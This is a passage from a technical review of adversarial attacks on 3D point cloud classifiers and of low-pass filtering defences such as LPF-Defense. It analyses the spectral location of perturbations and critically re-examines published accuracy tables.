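Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues argue that these points are part of what makes an object an airplane, and are not simply flaws of one network. A transfer test supports this. Points chosen by PointNet's saliency scores gave DGCNN an error rate of 17.00%, while points chosen by a geometric formula fitted to those scores gave 21.07%. If different networks depend on the same parts because those parts identify the object, that supports the first claim in the table but does not establish the third.

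### Measured sensitivity to local structure

Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, measured local sensitivity directly. They divided each cloud of 1,024 points into 32 regions and computed each region's Shapley value $\phi(i)$, which is its average contribution to the score over all combinations of the other regions. They then transformed the cloud in many ways $T$ and recorded how far the value ranged, with $Z$ as a normalising constant:

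$$a_i=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(\max_T\phi_{T(x)}(i)-\min_T\phi_{T(x)}(i)\Big)$$

The transformations included rotations of up to 45 degrees about each axis and small shifts that made every region either more or less like an edge, a flat surface or a solid lump. The averages for ModelNet10, a ten-category version of ModelNet40, were as follows.

| Network | Rotation | Edges | Surfaces | Lumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
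| PointNet | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| PointConv | 0.145 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| DGCNN | 0.174 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

Relative to the distance points moved, the local changes affected the networks more than rotation did, although their absolute effect was much smaller. A 45-degree rotation moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.77, while the local changes moved no point by more than 0.03. For PointNet++, lump sensitivity is a sixth of rotation sensitivity, but the movements were about 25 times smaller.

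Dependence on fine detail varies with the architecture. PointNet has the lowest local sensitivity, as expected of a network that processes points separately, and it lost the least accuracy when Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed the high band. PointConv comes second on both measures, and PointNet++ and DGCNN are the two most affected. On a second dataset, of ShapeNet objects, PointNet again has the lowest local sensitivity, but PointConv has the highest. Smoothing should therefore matter less for PointNet than for networks that use neighbourhoods.

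Shen and colleagues also report that most networks encode mainly local structures. They measured how much two regions together add to the score beyond what each adds alone, and found that this joint effect arose mostly when few other regions were present. A local structure is not necessarily high-frequency, since a region has about 32 points on average and could be a smooth, flat patch of tabletop.

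Their result on robust training does not fit the hypothesis well. They trained a fixed-graph version of DGCNN on adversarial rotations and shifts of the whole cloud. Its sensitivity to rotation fell from 0.174 to 0.034, while its sensitivity to edges rose from 0.017 to 0.022. The network became more robust to one kind of attack while relying more on local structure. Training against perturbations of individual points could have a different effect.

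### Whether networks use too much detail

Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025) compared networks with people in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*. They rebuilt 70 ModelNet40 objects out of small cubes and sampled new points from the cubes' surfaces. This replaces the local surface with artificial steps but keeps the overall shape. Sixty participants and two networks then classified the objects, choosing among ten categories.

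With cubes of side 0.1, DGCNN was right 95.71% of the time and people 84.3%. With cubes of side 0.2, DGCNN was right 74.29% of the time and people 66.8%. Judged against human accuracy, DGCNN does not depend too heavily on the local surface, although Fu and colleagues call it brittle because its accuracy dropped suddenly.

Thinning out the points had a different effect. With 20% left, people scored 86.4% and DGCNN 48.6%. DGCNN always uses 20 neighbours, which is about 2% of a full cloud but 10% of the thinned one, so its low score probably reflects a dependence on point spacing more than on surface detail. When Fu and colleagues added layers that progressively reduce the number of points inside the network, DGCNN's score rose to 82.9%.

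Some recent designs try to make networks use more detail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SM3D*, argue that state space models, a newer family of networks, lose useful edges and sharp curves because they suppress high frequencies. They add high-frequency components back through a learned gate, because they hold that not all of them help, and report 96.0% accuracy on ModelNet40. The network has other new parts too, so that figure doesn't show how much the added detail helps. *PointCHR* (2026) describes strongly curved points as the most informative for telling similar categories apart, and reports 93.7% on ModelNet40 and 92.7% on ScanObjectNN. These results are for clean accuracy, and a feature that improves clean accuracy may still be easy to attack.

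### The precedent in images

The idea that classifiers depend on fine detail came from image research. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers in terms of frequency. Fu and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which image networks were shown objects filled with the texture of other objects and tended to classify them by texture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) analysed classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that high frequencies had less influence on an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on attacked images, than on a standard one.

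Shapes may behave differently from images because removing their fine detail alters contours rather than texture. Blurring the fur in a photograph of an animal leaves the animal's outline recognisable. A point cloud that contains only coordinates has no such surface pattern, and CAD models have little roughness. A shape's contours lie partly in its high band, so a low-pass filter rounds off features such as the rim of a table. The filter also removes irregularities that come from randomly sampling the points and carry no information about the class.

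## Where adversarial changes fall in the spectrum

A low-pass filter removes only high-frequency detail, so the smoothing hypothesis holds only if adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency. The published support for this premise is a measurement on attacked shapes and an argument about which changes are hardest to see. Other researchers have built attacks that favour one part of the spectrum, which can show whether an attack can succeed without high-frequency changes.

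### The relative change of each coefficient

Naderi and colleagues compared the spherical-harmonic coefficients of ModelNet40 test shapes before and after an attack. For each coefficient they divided the size of the change by the original value, then averaged over the N test shapes:

$$\mathrm{Dis}_{lm}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{c_{lm,i}^{\text{adv}}-c_{lm,i}}{c_{lm,i}}\right|$$

They plotted these averages for several attacks and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies, so they concluded that most adversarial perturbations occur there. The method describes every shape on the same kind of grid of directions, so the comparison also works for attacks that add or drop points.

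Dividing each change by the original coefficient exaggerates changes to small coefficients. A coefficient of 1.0 that changes by 0.02 scores 2%, while a coefficient of 0.01 that changes by 0.005 scores 50%, even though its squared change is one-sixteenth as large. High-frequency coefficients are usually small, so even modest changes to them score highly.

Averaging over shapes makes this worse, because a few shapes with a coefficient near zero can dominate. Suppose a coefficient changes by 2% in 99 shapes and from 0.0001 to 0.0051 in the hundredth. That last change is 5,000%, which raises the average to 52%. Near-zero coefficients are common in man-made objects. A rectangular box, for example, looks the same when every point is reflected through the centre, so all its odd-degree coefficients are zero apart from sampling errors.

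A perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies would therefore look like a high-frequency one. Liu and colleagues' energy figures for the graph Fourier transform allow a rough calculation. Suppose random noise changes all 1,024 coefficients by the same amount. The last column below shows that amount relative to the typical coefficient size in each band, scaled so that the low band equals 1.

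| Band | Share of frequencies | Share of the shape's energy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–99) | 10% | 75% | 1 |
| Middle (100–399) | 29% | 15% | 3.9 |
| High (400–1,023) | 61% | 10% | 6.8 |

Naderi and colleagues used a different transform, but its energy is also concentrated at low frequencies. If an object's radius varies by 40% around its mean, degree 0 alone has 86% of the energy. Their plot therefore can't distinguish an attack concentrated at high frequencies from random jitter. Plotting the squared change in each band for both the attack and jitter of equal size could show the difference.

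The table also gives a baseline for any claim that "most" of a perturbation is in the high band. Noise spread evenly across all frequencies has 61% of its energy in that band, because the band contains 61% of the frequencies. A filter that keeps only the lowest 100 frequencies would remove 90% of that noise's energy and reduce its L2 size to 31% of the original. Filtering can therefore weaken a perturbation considerably even if the perturbation isn't concentrated in fine detail.

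### Equal energy in ten bands

Li and colleagues ask which perturbations of a given energy are hardest to notice, and reason that attackers will favour those.

The Chamfer distance gives an attacker no reason to prefer one frequency over another. As long as each point's nearest counterpart is its own other position, the two-way Chamfer distance depends only on the total energy of the displacements $\Delta$. The graph transform preserves that total:

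$$D_C=\frac{2}{N}\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2=\frac{2}{N}\sum_k\|\hat\Delta_k\|^2$$

Li and colleagues therefore use the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. They define it on the neighbour graph, one coordinate at a time. Points whose coordinate increases have a surplus, which moves along the graph's links to fill the deficits at points whose coordinate decreases.

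An equivalent definition is the largest possible value of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i\Delta_i$, where m is any list of numbers that differ by at most 1 across each link. Li and colleagues replace the limit on each link with a looser limit on the sum of squared differences over all |E| links. They also exclude the pattern with eigenvalue 0, which shifts the whole shape. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

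$$\mathrm{EMD}\le\frac{\sqrt{|E|}}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{k\ge 2}\frac{\hat\Delta_k^{2}}{\lambda_k}}$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is in the denominator, so energy at a high frequency adds less to the bound than the same energy at a low one.

The eight-point ring used earlier to explain frequency shows why. The alternating change raises every other point by 0.05 and lowers the rest by the same amount. Cancelling it means moving four surpluses of 0.05 one link each, which takes 0.2 units of work. The slow cosine wave of equal L2 size has its surplus on one side of the ring and its deficit on the other, so some of the surplus has to travel four links, and the total work is 0.48.

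Li and colleagues divided the spectrum into ten bands of equal width and added a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 to each band in turn. The Chamfer distance stayed nearly constant across bands, while the earth mover's distance fell clearly as the frequency rose. In the pictures, a low-frequency perturbation bent the shape and a high-frequency one looked like fine surface noise.

This experiment shows how a perturbation's frequency affects two distances, but it doesn't measure how the energy of real attacks is distributed across frequencies. Inferring that distribution from the experiment requires assuming that attackers try to keep the earth mover's distance small. The common attacks penalise other quantities, such as L2, Chamfer or Hausdorff distance. According to Li and colleagues' derivation, an attacker who penalises only the Chamfer distance gains nothing by moving the perturbation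 to high frequencies.

The size of the perturbation may also matter. The earth mover's distance between two point clouds is usually found by pairing each altered point with an original one so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. If no point moves more than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, this pairing matches every point with its own old position, and the perturbation's frequency has no effect on the result. In a cloud of 1,024 points, a perturbation with an L2 size of 2 typically moves each point by about 0.06. That is more than half the 0.11 spacing of points spread evenly over a unit sphere, so some of the measured fall may not occur with smaller perturbations.

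By other measures of visibility, low-frequency changes are less visible. A simple measure of roughness, the sum of squared differences across the links, is 0.080 for the alternating change on the ring and 0.012 for the slow wave, so an attacker who penalises roughness has a strong reason to choose the slow wave. The curvature penalty in GeoA3 and the penalty on isolated points in the kNN attack both discourage irregular changes.

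### Attacks on the graph Fourier coefficients

GSDA (Graph Spectral Domain Attack), by Hu and colleagues, alters the coefficients directly. It adds a change $\delta_k$ to each coefficient $\hat x_k$, converts the result back to a point cloud and feeds it to the network. The gradient then shows how to adjust the changes, and the attack repeats this for 500 steps. It rewards a high score for the target class and penalises both Chamfer and Hausdorff distance. A limit also ties each change to the size of its coefficient:

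$$-\varepsilon\le\delta_k/\hat x_k\le\varepsilon$$

The success rate came close to 100% at ε = 3, which lets each coefficient change by up to three times its size. A coefficient of 1.0 may change by up to 3, and a coefficient of 0.01 by up to 0.03. This limit is meant to preserve the natural decline from large to small coefficients, but it also allows the largest absolute changes at low frequencies. An attack that changed every coefficient by the maximum would score the same at every frequency on a relative measure like the one Naderi and colleagues used.

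Hu and colleagues also restricted the attack to parts of the spectrum. Attacks on only the low or only the high band caused the same kinds of distortion as the noise they had added to an airplane. They judged the changes least visible when the attack could alter any part of the spectrum. They based this judgement only on pictures, but it doesn't fit well with the view that a careful attacker will stay in the high band.

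The same group's next attack, GSDA++, does aim for the high band. Liu and colleagues multiply each coefficient instead of adding to it:

$$\hat x_k'=w_k\,(h_0+h_1\lambda_k+h_2\lambda_k^2+h_3\lambda_k^3+h_4\lambda_k^4)\,\hat x_k$$

The attack learns one weight $w_k$ for every frequency and five numbers $h_0$ to $h_4$ for the whole shape. It also penalizes, but does not prevent, changes to the lowest b = 400 frequencies. The penalty is the L2 distance between the original and altered clouds after removing all higher frequencies from both.

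Liu and colleagues compared attacks on 250 ModelNet40 test shapes, 25 from each of ten categories, that the networks had classified correctly. Every attack in the table succeeded 100% of the time on all three networks. Each cell gives the reported L2 distance, then the Chamfer distance. AOF, described below, concentrates on the low band.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
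| GeoA3 | 0.4385 / 0.0064 | 0.4772 / 0.0198 | 0.4933 / 0.0176 |
| AOF | 0.4142 / 0.0179 | 0.4471 / 0.0294 | 0.4583 / 0.0265 |
| GSDA | 0.1741 / 0.0007 | 0.2072 / 0.0081 | 0.2160 / 0.0104 |
| GSDA++ without low-band penalty | 0.1975 / 0.0029 | 0.2031 / 0.0102 | 0.2062 / 0.0164 |
| GSDA++ | 0.1517 / 0.0006 | 0.1664 / 0.0065 | 0.1731 / 0.0072 |

These figures are useful for ranking attacks but not for judging their absolute size. For GSDA++ on PointNet, Liu and colleagues report an L2 size of 0.1517 when measured in coordinates and 0.758 when measured in coefficients, although the two should be equal. The Chamfer distance of 0.0006 fits the larger figure, since 0.758² divided by 1,024 is 0.00056. The coordinate L2 values therefore seem to use a different scale.

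The comparison shows that an attack can succeed while largely preserving the lowest 400 frequencies, which contain almost 90% of a shape's energy. It doesn't show that attacks naturally concentrate in the high band, because the penalty in this attack pushes changes there. The variant without the penalty also succeeded every time. According to Liu and colleagues, its perturbations were already hard to see, and the penalty mainly reduced remaining distortions in places such as the legs of a chair.

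Surprisingly, the penalty also reduced the other distances on PointNet, with the Chamfer distance falling from 0.0029 to 0.0006 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.0071 to 0.0028. Both variants were already designed to minimise these distances, and an extra restriction can't improve the best achievable result. The variant without the penalty therefore probably produced much larger perturbations than necessary. The smaller distances may be due as much to an easier search as to any advantage of high frequencies.

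The choice of graph had little effect on GSDA++. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of neighbours K from 5 to 40 on PointNet, the success rate stayed at 100% and the Hausdorff distance stayed between 0.0027 and 0.0032.

### Attacks that change the overall shape

AOF (Attack on Frequency) mostly perturbs the low end of the spectrum. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wanted an attack that transfers well to other networks. They reasoned that the low band contains the features that define an object, while the high band contains "noisy" features that differ from network to network, so a low-band perturbation should depend less on the particular network.

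The attack splits a perturbation into a low-band part and a high-band part, using the graph patterns of the original cloud. It then tests two altered shapes. One is the whole shape plus the whole perturbation, called $x'$. The other, $x'_{\text{low}}$, contains only the low band of the shape and the low band of the perturbation. The attack tries to make the network misclassify both:

$$\text{loss}=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x')+\gamma\,\ell(x'_{\text{low}})\qquad\gamma=0.25$$

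At each step, AOF adjusts the low-frequency part of the perturbation and then clips any coordinate change that exceeds a fixed limit. Clipping can put some high-frequency change back, so AOF favours low frequencies but is not strictly limited to them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting shapes as having more deformation than outliers, and report significantly better transfer than earlier attacks.

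AOF reached 100% success in the comparison above, so attacks that favour the low band can work as reliably as attacks that avoid it. Liu and colleagues attribute AOF's large distances to distortion of the object's contours. The figures only partly support this. AOF's Chamfer distance is 1.5 to 2.8 times that of GeoA3 across the three networks, but its L2 distance is slightly smaller. Its L2 distance is about 2.7 times that of GSDA++. AOF may also move points further than a low-band attack has to, because it is designed to transfer within a fixed limit, not to minimise distance.

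The transfer results for GSDA++ cast doubt on whether high-frequency weaknesses are specific to one network. GSDA++ shapes computed against DGCNN fooled PointNet++ 84.79% of the time, compared with 24.24% for GeoA3. The earlier GSDA, which has no low-band penalty, scored 84.49%. Pushing the attack towards the high band therefore didn't reduce its transfer, although other parts of the method also changed. Transfer from PointNet was much lower, with GSDA++ shapes fooling PointNet++ 15.27% of the time and DGCNN 10.30%.

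Mesh attacks can exclude high frequencies altogether. Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations*, attack classifiers of deformable shapes, such as human bodies in different poses. They write the displacement of all vertices as a sum of the first k patterns of the mesh Laplacian. If Φ holds those patterns as columns and v holds their weights for the three coordinates, the altered mesh is

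$$X'=X+\Phi v$$

With k = 40, the attack can adjust only 120 numbers, three for each of 40 smooth patterns, however many vertices the mesh has. No combination of these patterns varies fast enough to produce rapid jitter. Only the displacement has to be smooth, so the original mesh keeps all its detail.

The attacker looks for the smallest distortion that brings the target class's score above all the others. Mariani and colleagues measure distortion by how much the distances between nearby vertices change, where "nearby" on a mesh means within three edges. This measure allows a limb to bend or an object to shift but penalises stretching of the surface.

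In one of their examples, the attack turns a person in a "wide step" pose into one that the classifier labels "standing", and the deformation looks natural. In another, the attack failed with a bandwidth of k = 10 and succeeded with k = 50 and k = 100, but the change became more noticeable as k grew, with a distorted head and elongated fingers. Allowing higher frequencies helped the attack fool the classifier but also made the change easier to spot, the opposite of what Li and colleagues' argument implies for point clouds.

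A low-pass filter with a cut-off above the 20 patterns that Rampini and colleagues typically use would leave their smooth displacements almost unchanged.

### Indirect evidence from filtered shapes

Filtering an attacked shape shows whether the attack still works without its high-frequency part. Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on original and low-pass shapes, then filtered the attacked shapes. GSDA++ succeeded 12.58% of the time, compared with 64.85% for GeoA3. GeoA3 searches over point coordinates and is not designed to favor any frequency band. Its high success rate suggests that much of its effect came from frequencies that the filter kept. However, Liu and colleagues also changed the network's training, so the result combines the effects of filtering and training.

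Li and colleagues tested a plain low-pass filter against five attacks and took its good results as a sign that imperceptible perturbations are mainly high-frequency. The results varied by attack. With DGCNN on ModelNet40, the filter brought accuracy back to 83.98% under GSDA but only to 63.17% under HiT-ADV, which hides deformations in areas where the surface is already complex and sharply curved. Across four networks and two datasets, accuracy after filtering was lowest under HiT-ADV in seven of the eight combinations. HiT-ADV would produce this pattern if it put more of its change into lower frequencies, but a larger perturbation could produce it too.

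### How the attacker's constraint sets the frequency

These results fit the view that a perturbation's place in the spectrum depends on what the attacker tries to keep invisible. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let $w_k$ be the network's sensitivity to pattern k, so that a small change $\delta_k$ lowers the correct class's margin by $w_k\delta_k$. Let $a_k$ be the price that the attacker's visibility measure puts on that pattern. The attacker then solves

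$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_k w_k\delta_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k a_k\delta_k^2\le B$$

and the best choice is

$$\delta_k\propto\frac{w_k}{a_k}$$

A plain L2 budget gives every frequency component a weight of 1, so the perturbation follows the network's sensitivities. A roughness penalty weights component $k$ by $\lambda_k$, which pushes the attack towards low frequencies, while a penalty based on Li and colleagues' bound weights it by $1/\lambda_k$, which pushes the attack towards high frequencies.

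For the ring, if a network is equally sensitive to the slow cosine wave ($\lambda$ = 0.586) and the alternating change ($\lambda$ = 4), the attacker divides the energy between them as follows.

| What the attacker limits | Energy in the slow wave | Energy in the alternating change |
|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 50% | 50% |
| Roughness | 98% | 2% |
| Bound on the earth mover's distance | 2% | 98% |

The network is the same in all three rows, yet its adversarial perturbations range from almost purely low-frequency to almost purely high-frequency. Real networks respond nonlinearly and have unequal sensitivities, so the shift will usually be less extreme. Sensitivity also matters because if a network did not respond to a band at all, with $w_k=0$ throughout it, an attack would gain nothing by changing that band, whatever the penalties.

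Whether a change is visible also depends on how the shape is displayed. Mariani and colleagues point out that small shifts of individual points can escape notice in a point cloud but become obvious when the object is rendered as a surface, because shading reveals the roughness. An attacker who must fool people viewing a mesh therefore has reason to use smooth deformations, while an attacker working with bare point clouds can hide jitter among the irregularities of sampling. Maiya and colleagues argued something similar for images in 2021.

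On this view, Naderi and colleagues may be right about the attacks they tested, but their result may not hold for others. GSDA++ and AOF favour opposite ends of the spectrum, and both succeeded every time against the same networks. The remaining argument for the high band is that GSDA++ needed much smaller perturbations than AOF, by the distances that Liu and colleagues reported. Attackers who minimise those distances on point clouds may well drift towards high frequencies, but the evidence does not show that they must stay there once a defender starts to filter.

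## Training classifiers on smoothed shapes

If an attack mostly changes fine detail, smoothing the attacked shape should undo much of the damage. But smoothing also makes the shape look different from those the classifier was trained on. LPF-Defense, by Naderi and colleagues, therefore trains the classifier on smoothed shapes and also smooths attacked shapes before classifying them. Liu and colleagues propose a similar defence against their own attack, GSDA++.

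### How LPF-Defense smooths a shape

LPF-Defense filters each point cloud with spherical harmonics. It records the shape as one radius for each direction on a grid, multiplies the harmonic coefficients by Gaussian weights of width S, and rebuilds the points from the result. It replaces any missing points with random duplicates.

Naderi and colleagues tried seven values of S between 0 and 100 and chose 20. The weights for four of these values are as follows.

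| Degree | S = 8 | S = 12 | S = 20 | S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 31 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

At S = 20 the filter is mild. Degrees 0 to 31 have 32² = 1,024 coefficients, as many as the cloud has points. One wave at degree 31 spans about 12° of arc, roughly twice the gap between neighbouring points if the points are evenly spread. A cloud of this size can't represent much finer variation, and the filter still keeps 30% of the amplitude at degree 31. If an attack jittered the radii with equal strength across all 1,024 coefficients, the filter would leave 61% of the jitter's L2 norm.

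The filter changes only a point's distance from the centroid, so if an attacker moves a point sideways, the rebuilt point keeps its new direction from the centroid, apart from rounding to the grid.

S = 20 was chosen partly because a plot of relative changes in the coefficients showed most of the change beyond the first 20 degrees. But S is the width of a gradual decline, so the filter weakens but does not remove the degrees where Naderi and colleagues locate the attacks.

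Naderi and colleagues measured a time of 74 milliseconds for filtering one point cloud on an NVIDIA Tesla T4 graphics processor. Outlier removal, which deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, takes 2.6 milliseconds. IF-Defense, which moves the points of a suspect cloud back towards an estimated surface, takes 164 milliseconds.

### LPF1 and LPF2

The defence has two versions. LPF1 trains the network on smoothed shapes only, and LPF2 trains it on smoothed and original shapes together. Both smooth the attacked shapes before classifying them.

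Naderi and colleagues contrast LPF2 with adversarial training, which adds attacked shapes to the training set. They believe attacked shapes add high-frequency features that don't prepare a network for unfamiliar attacks, while smoothed copies direct it toward low-frequency ones.

The defence was tested on all 2,468 test shapes of ModelNet40. For the targeted attacks, each shape had a randomly chosen wrong class as its target, which stayed the same throughout. PAGN is a version of adversarial training that generates several types of perturbation. The robust accuracies (in %) for PointNet were as follows:

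| PointNet, ModelNet40 | Shift-L2 | Add-CD | Add-HD | kNN | Drop-100 | Drop-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.55 | 60.02 | 33.03 |
| Outlier removal | 82.75 | 82.63 | 82.46 | 76.58 | 64.33 | 43.05 |
| IF-Defense | 86.31 | 86.84 | 86.73 | 82.74 | 77.74 | 66.97 |
| Adversarial training (Shift-L2) | 43.28 | 49.35 | 53.47 | 39.22 | 70.23 | 65.79 |
| Adversarial training (PAGN) | 84.83 | 61.75 | 64.35 | 65.46 | 66.29 | 49.61 |
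| LPF1 | 84.97 | 85.13 | 84.85 | 83.59 | 77.10 | 61.16 |
| LPF2 | 86.91 | 87.32 | 86.99 | 86.02 | 81.64 | 68.52 |

LPF2 has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over IF-Defense under Shift-L2 is only 0.6 percentage points, or about 15 shapes. Naderi and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a lead this small could be due to chance. They also write that IF-Defense does about 0.9 points better than LPF2 under the kNN attack, but their table shows LPF2 ahead by 3.3 points.

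The results for PointNet++ and DGCNN are more mixed.

| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | Shift-L2 | Add-CD | Add-HD | kNN | Drop-100 | Drop-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00 | 7.29 | 6.32 | 0.00 | 80.28 | 68.89 |
| Outlier removal | 77.64 | 72.93 | 72.40 | 61.42 | 74.09 | 69.28 |
| IF-Defense | 86.97 | 80.21 | 76.15 | 85.59 | 84.61 | 78.99 |
| Adversarial training (Shift-L2) | 20.45 | 13.01 | 10.12 | 9.05 | 80.51 | 66.98 |
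| LPF1 | 83.31 | 80.35 | 74.03 | 83.59 | 72.16 | 66.53 |
| LPF2 | 85.90 | 83.43 | 77.23 | 86.55 | 86.87 | 81.12 |

| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | Shift-L2 | Add-CD | Add-HD | kNN | Drop-100 | Drop-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 19.23 | 74.54 | 56.53 |
| Outlier removal | 76.61 | 72.49 | 63.81 | 55.93 | 64.59 | 58.99 |
| IF-Defense | 85.49 | 84.15 | 72.88 | 82.28 | 83.41 | 73.31 |
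| Adversarial training (Shift-L2) | 13.21 | 6.45 | 6.41 | 15.75 | 75.42 | 54.97 |
| LPF1 | 78.97 | 72.16 | 68.52 | 84.04 | 86.99 | 80.19 |
| LPF2 | 78.69 | 73.63 | 68.68 | 85.53 | 88.65 | 82.41 |

On DGCNN, LPF2 scores 6.8 points below IF-Defense under Shift-L2 and 10.5 points below it under Add-CD. A mild filter leaves part of the perturbation in place, and DGCNN is more sensitive to local structure than PointNet. These two facts may explain the gap, but not completely, because LPF2 does much better on PointNet++, which is about as sensitive as DGCNN.

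The other two datasets were tested with PointNet only.

| PointNet | Shift-L2 | Add-CD | Add-HD | kNN | Drop-100 | Drop-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ScanObjectNN** | | | | | | |
| No defence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.14 | 64.37 | 54.56 |
| Outlier removal | 75.73 | 77.45 | 74.01 | 75.22 | 67.47 | 57.49 |
| IF-Defense | 76.00 | 76.24 | 75.73 | 74.52 | 67.46 | 60.92 |
| LPF1 | 76.08 | 76.94 | 74.70 | 75.56 | 74.01 | 66.78 |
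| LPF2 | 77.28 | 77.97 | 71.94 | 76.93 | 71.94 | 68.50 |
| **ShapeNet (8 classes)** | | | | | | |
| No defence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.51 | 86.36 | 80.03 |
| Outlier removal | 93.02 | 93.83 | 93.18 | 92.69 | 87.34 | 82.14 |
| IF-Defense | 93.51 | 93.34 | 93.18 | 92.86 | 89.12 | 85.71 |
| LPF1 | 90.26 | 90.75 | 91.23 | 90.10 | 90.10 | 86.04 |
| LPF2 | 93.34 | 94.32 | 93.83 | 92.21 | 91.07 | 87.50 |

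Small differences in this table mean little. Nearly all the ScanObjectNN accuracies are whole multiples of 1/581 (77.28% is 449 out of 581), which suggests the test set had 581 objects, not the stated 2,882. In that case, LPF2 beats IF-Defense under Shift-L2 by about seven objects. On ShapeNet, LPF2 beats outlier removal under the same attack by two objects out of 616.

Across the five combinations of network and dataset, LPF2 beats IF-Defense in all ten comparisons under attacks that drop points, but in only 13 of 20 under attacks that move or add them. The main gains that Naderi and colleagues report, 3.8 percentage points for Drop-100 and 4.26 for Drop-200, are averages over the three networks on ModelNet40. The Drop-200 average is largely due to DGCNN, where LPF2 leads by 9.1 percentage points.

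Naderi and colleagues argue that a network is robust because it has never learned the high-frequency components. This is hard to reconcile with their results for LPF1 and LPF2. LPF1 matches that description, but LPF2, which trains on the originals with all their detail, is more accurate in 27 of the 30 comparisons. Under drop attacks on PointNet++, LPF1 does worse than no defence.

### How much outlier removal contributes

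For attacks that move or add points, Naderi and colleagues run outlier removal before the low-pass filter. To illustrate the benefit, they show one shape attacked with added points, where the filter alone removes most of the stray points but leaves two, outlier removal alone leaves a few close to the object, and the combination leaves the fewest.

The accuracies of LPF1 and LPF2 under these attacks therefore reflect two defences applied in sequence. Outlier removal alone raises PointNet's accuracy under Shift-L2 from 0% to 82.75%, and LPF2 adds 4.2 percentage points. The table gives LPF2's accuracy minus the accuracy with outlier removal alone, in percentage points.

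| Network and dataset | Shift-L2 | Add-CD | Add-HD | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | +4.2 | +4.7 | +4.5 | +9.4 |
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | +8.3 | +10.5 | +4.8 | +25.1 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | +2.1 | +1.1 | +4.9 | +29.6 |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | +1.6 | +0.5 | −2.1 | +1.7 |
| PointNet, ShapeNet | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.5 |

These differences combine the effects of the filter and retraining. For PointNet on ModelNet40, LPF2 is 4.0 points more accurate than outlier removal on unaltered shapes, so most of its advantage under Shift-L2, Add-CD and Add-HD could come from the classifier being more accurate in general.

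The large differences under the kNN attack, which keeps its points close to the surface, are harder to explain that way. LPF2 raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on PointNet++ and 30 on DGCNN. Retraining alone is unlikely to have this effect, since adversarially trained versions of the same networks reach only 9.05% and 15.75%. This is the best evidence that smoothing helps against attacks that move points.

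The experiments don't report accuracy on smoothed, unattacked shapes, which would be a fair baseline for judging how much harm an attack still does after smoothing. With LPF1, PointNet++ classifies 83.31% of shapes correctly under Shift-L2 but only 76.17% of unaltered shapes. The most likely reason is that the unaltered shapes weren't smoothed before going into the network. Naderi and colleagues say they compared clean accuracies on the original test shapes, which would have put a network trained only on smoothed shapes at a disadvantage.

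### Why the gains under drop attacks need another explanation

Drop attacks delete points without moving the rest, so a filter has no displaced points to correct. LPF-Defense does not fill the gaps either, because it creates points only in directions where the attacked shape still has a point. Even so, LPF2 raises PointNet's accuracy under Drop-200 from 33.03% to 68.52%.

Naderi and colleagues explain this by saying that drop attacks typically remove corners and edges, and that their network has already learned from shapes without them. Another explanation is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training shapes so that a network tolerates more variation. Smoothing also thins out the training shapes, because points that are hidden behind others or share a grid direction can be replaced by duplicates. The network therefore trains on shapes with missing points, which could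 help it withstand drop attacks even if the smoothness itself does not matter.

Results from adversarial training support this explanation for PointNet. Training on Shift-L2 attacks includes neither smoothed shapes nor shapes with missing parts, yet it raises PointNet's accuracy under Drop-200 to 65.79%, close to the accuracy with LPF2. On PointNet++ and DGCNN, however, the same training slightly lowers accuracy, while LPF2 raises it by 12 and 26 points. Simply adding training shapes is therefore not enough, at least for those networks.

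The gains may also be larger for rare classes. Naderi and colleagues report F1 scores for ShapeNet. F1 combines the share of a class's shapes that the network identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Under Drop-200, LPF2 has an F1 score of 78.1% and IF-Defense has 64.8%, although their accuracies differ by only 1.8 points. The F1 gap could be this much wider if the scores are averaged over classes, so that small classes count as much as large ones.

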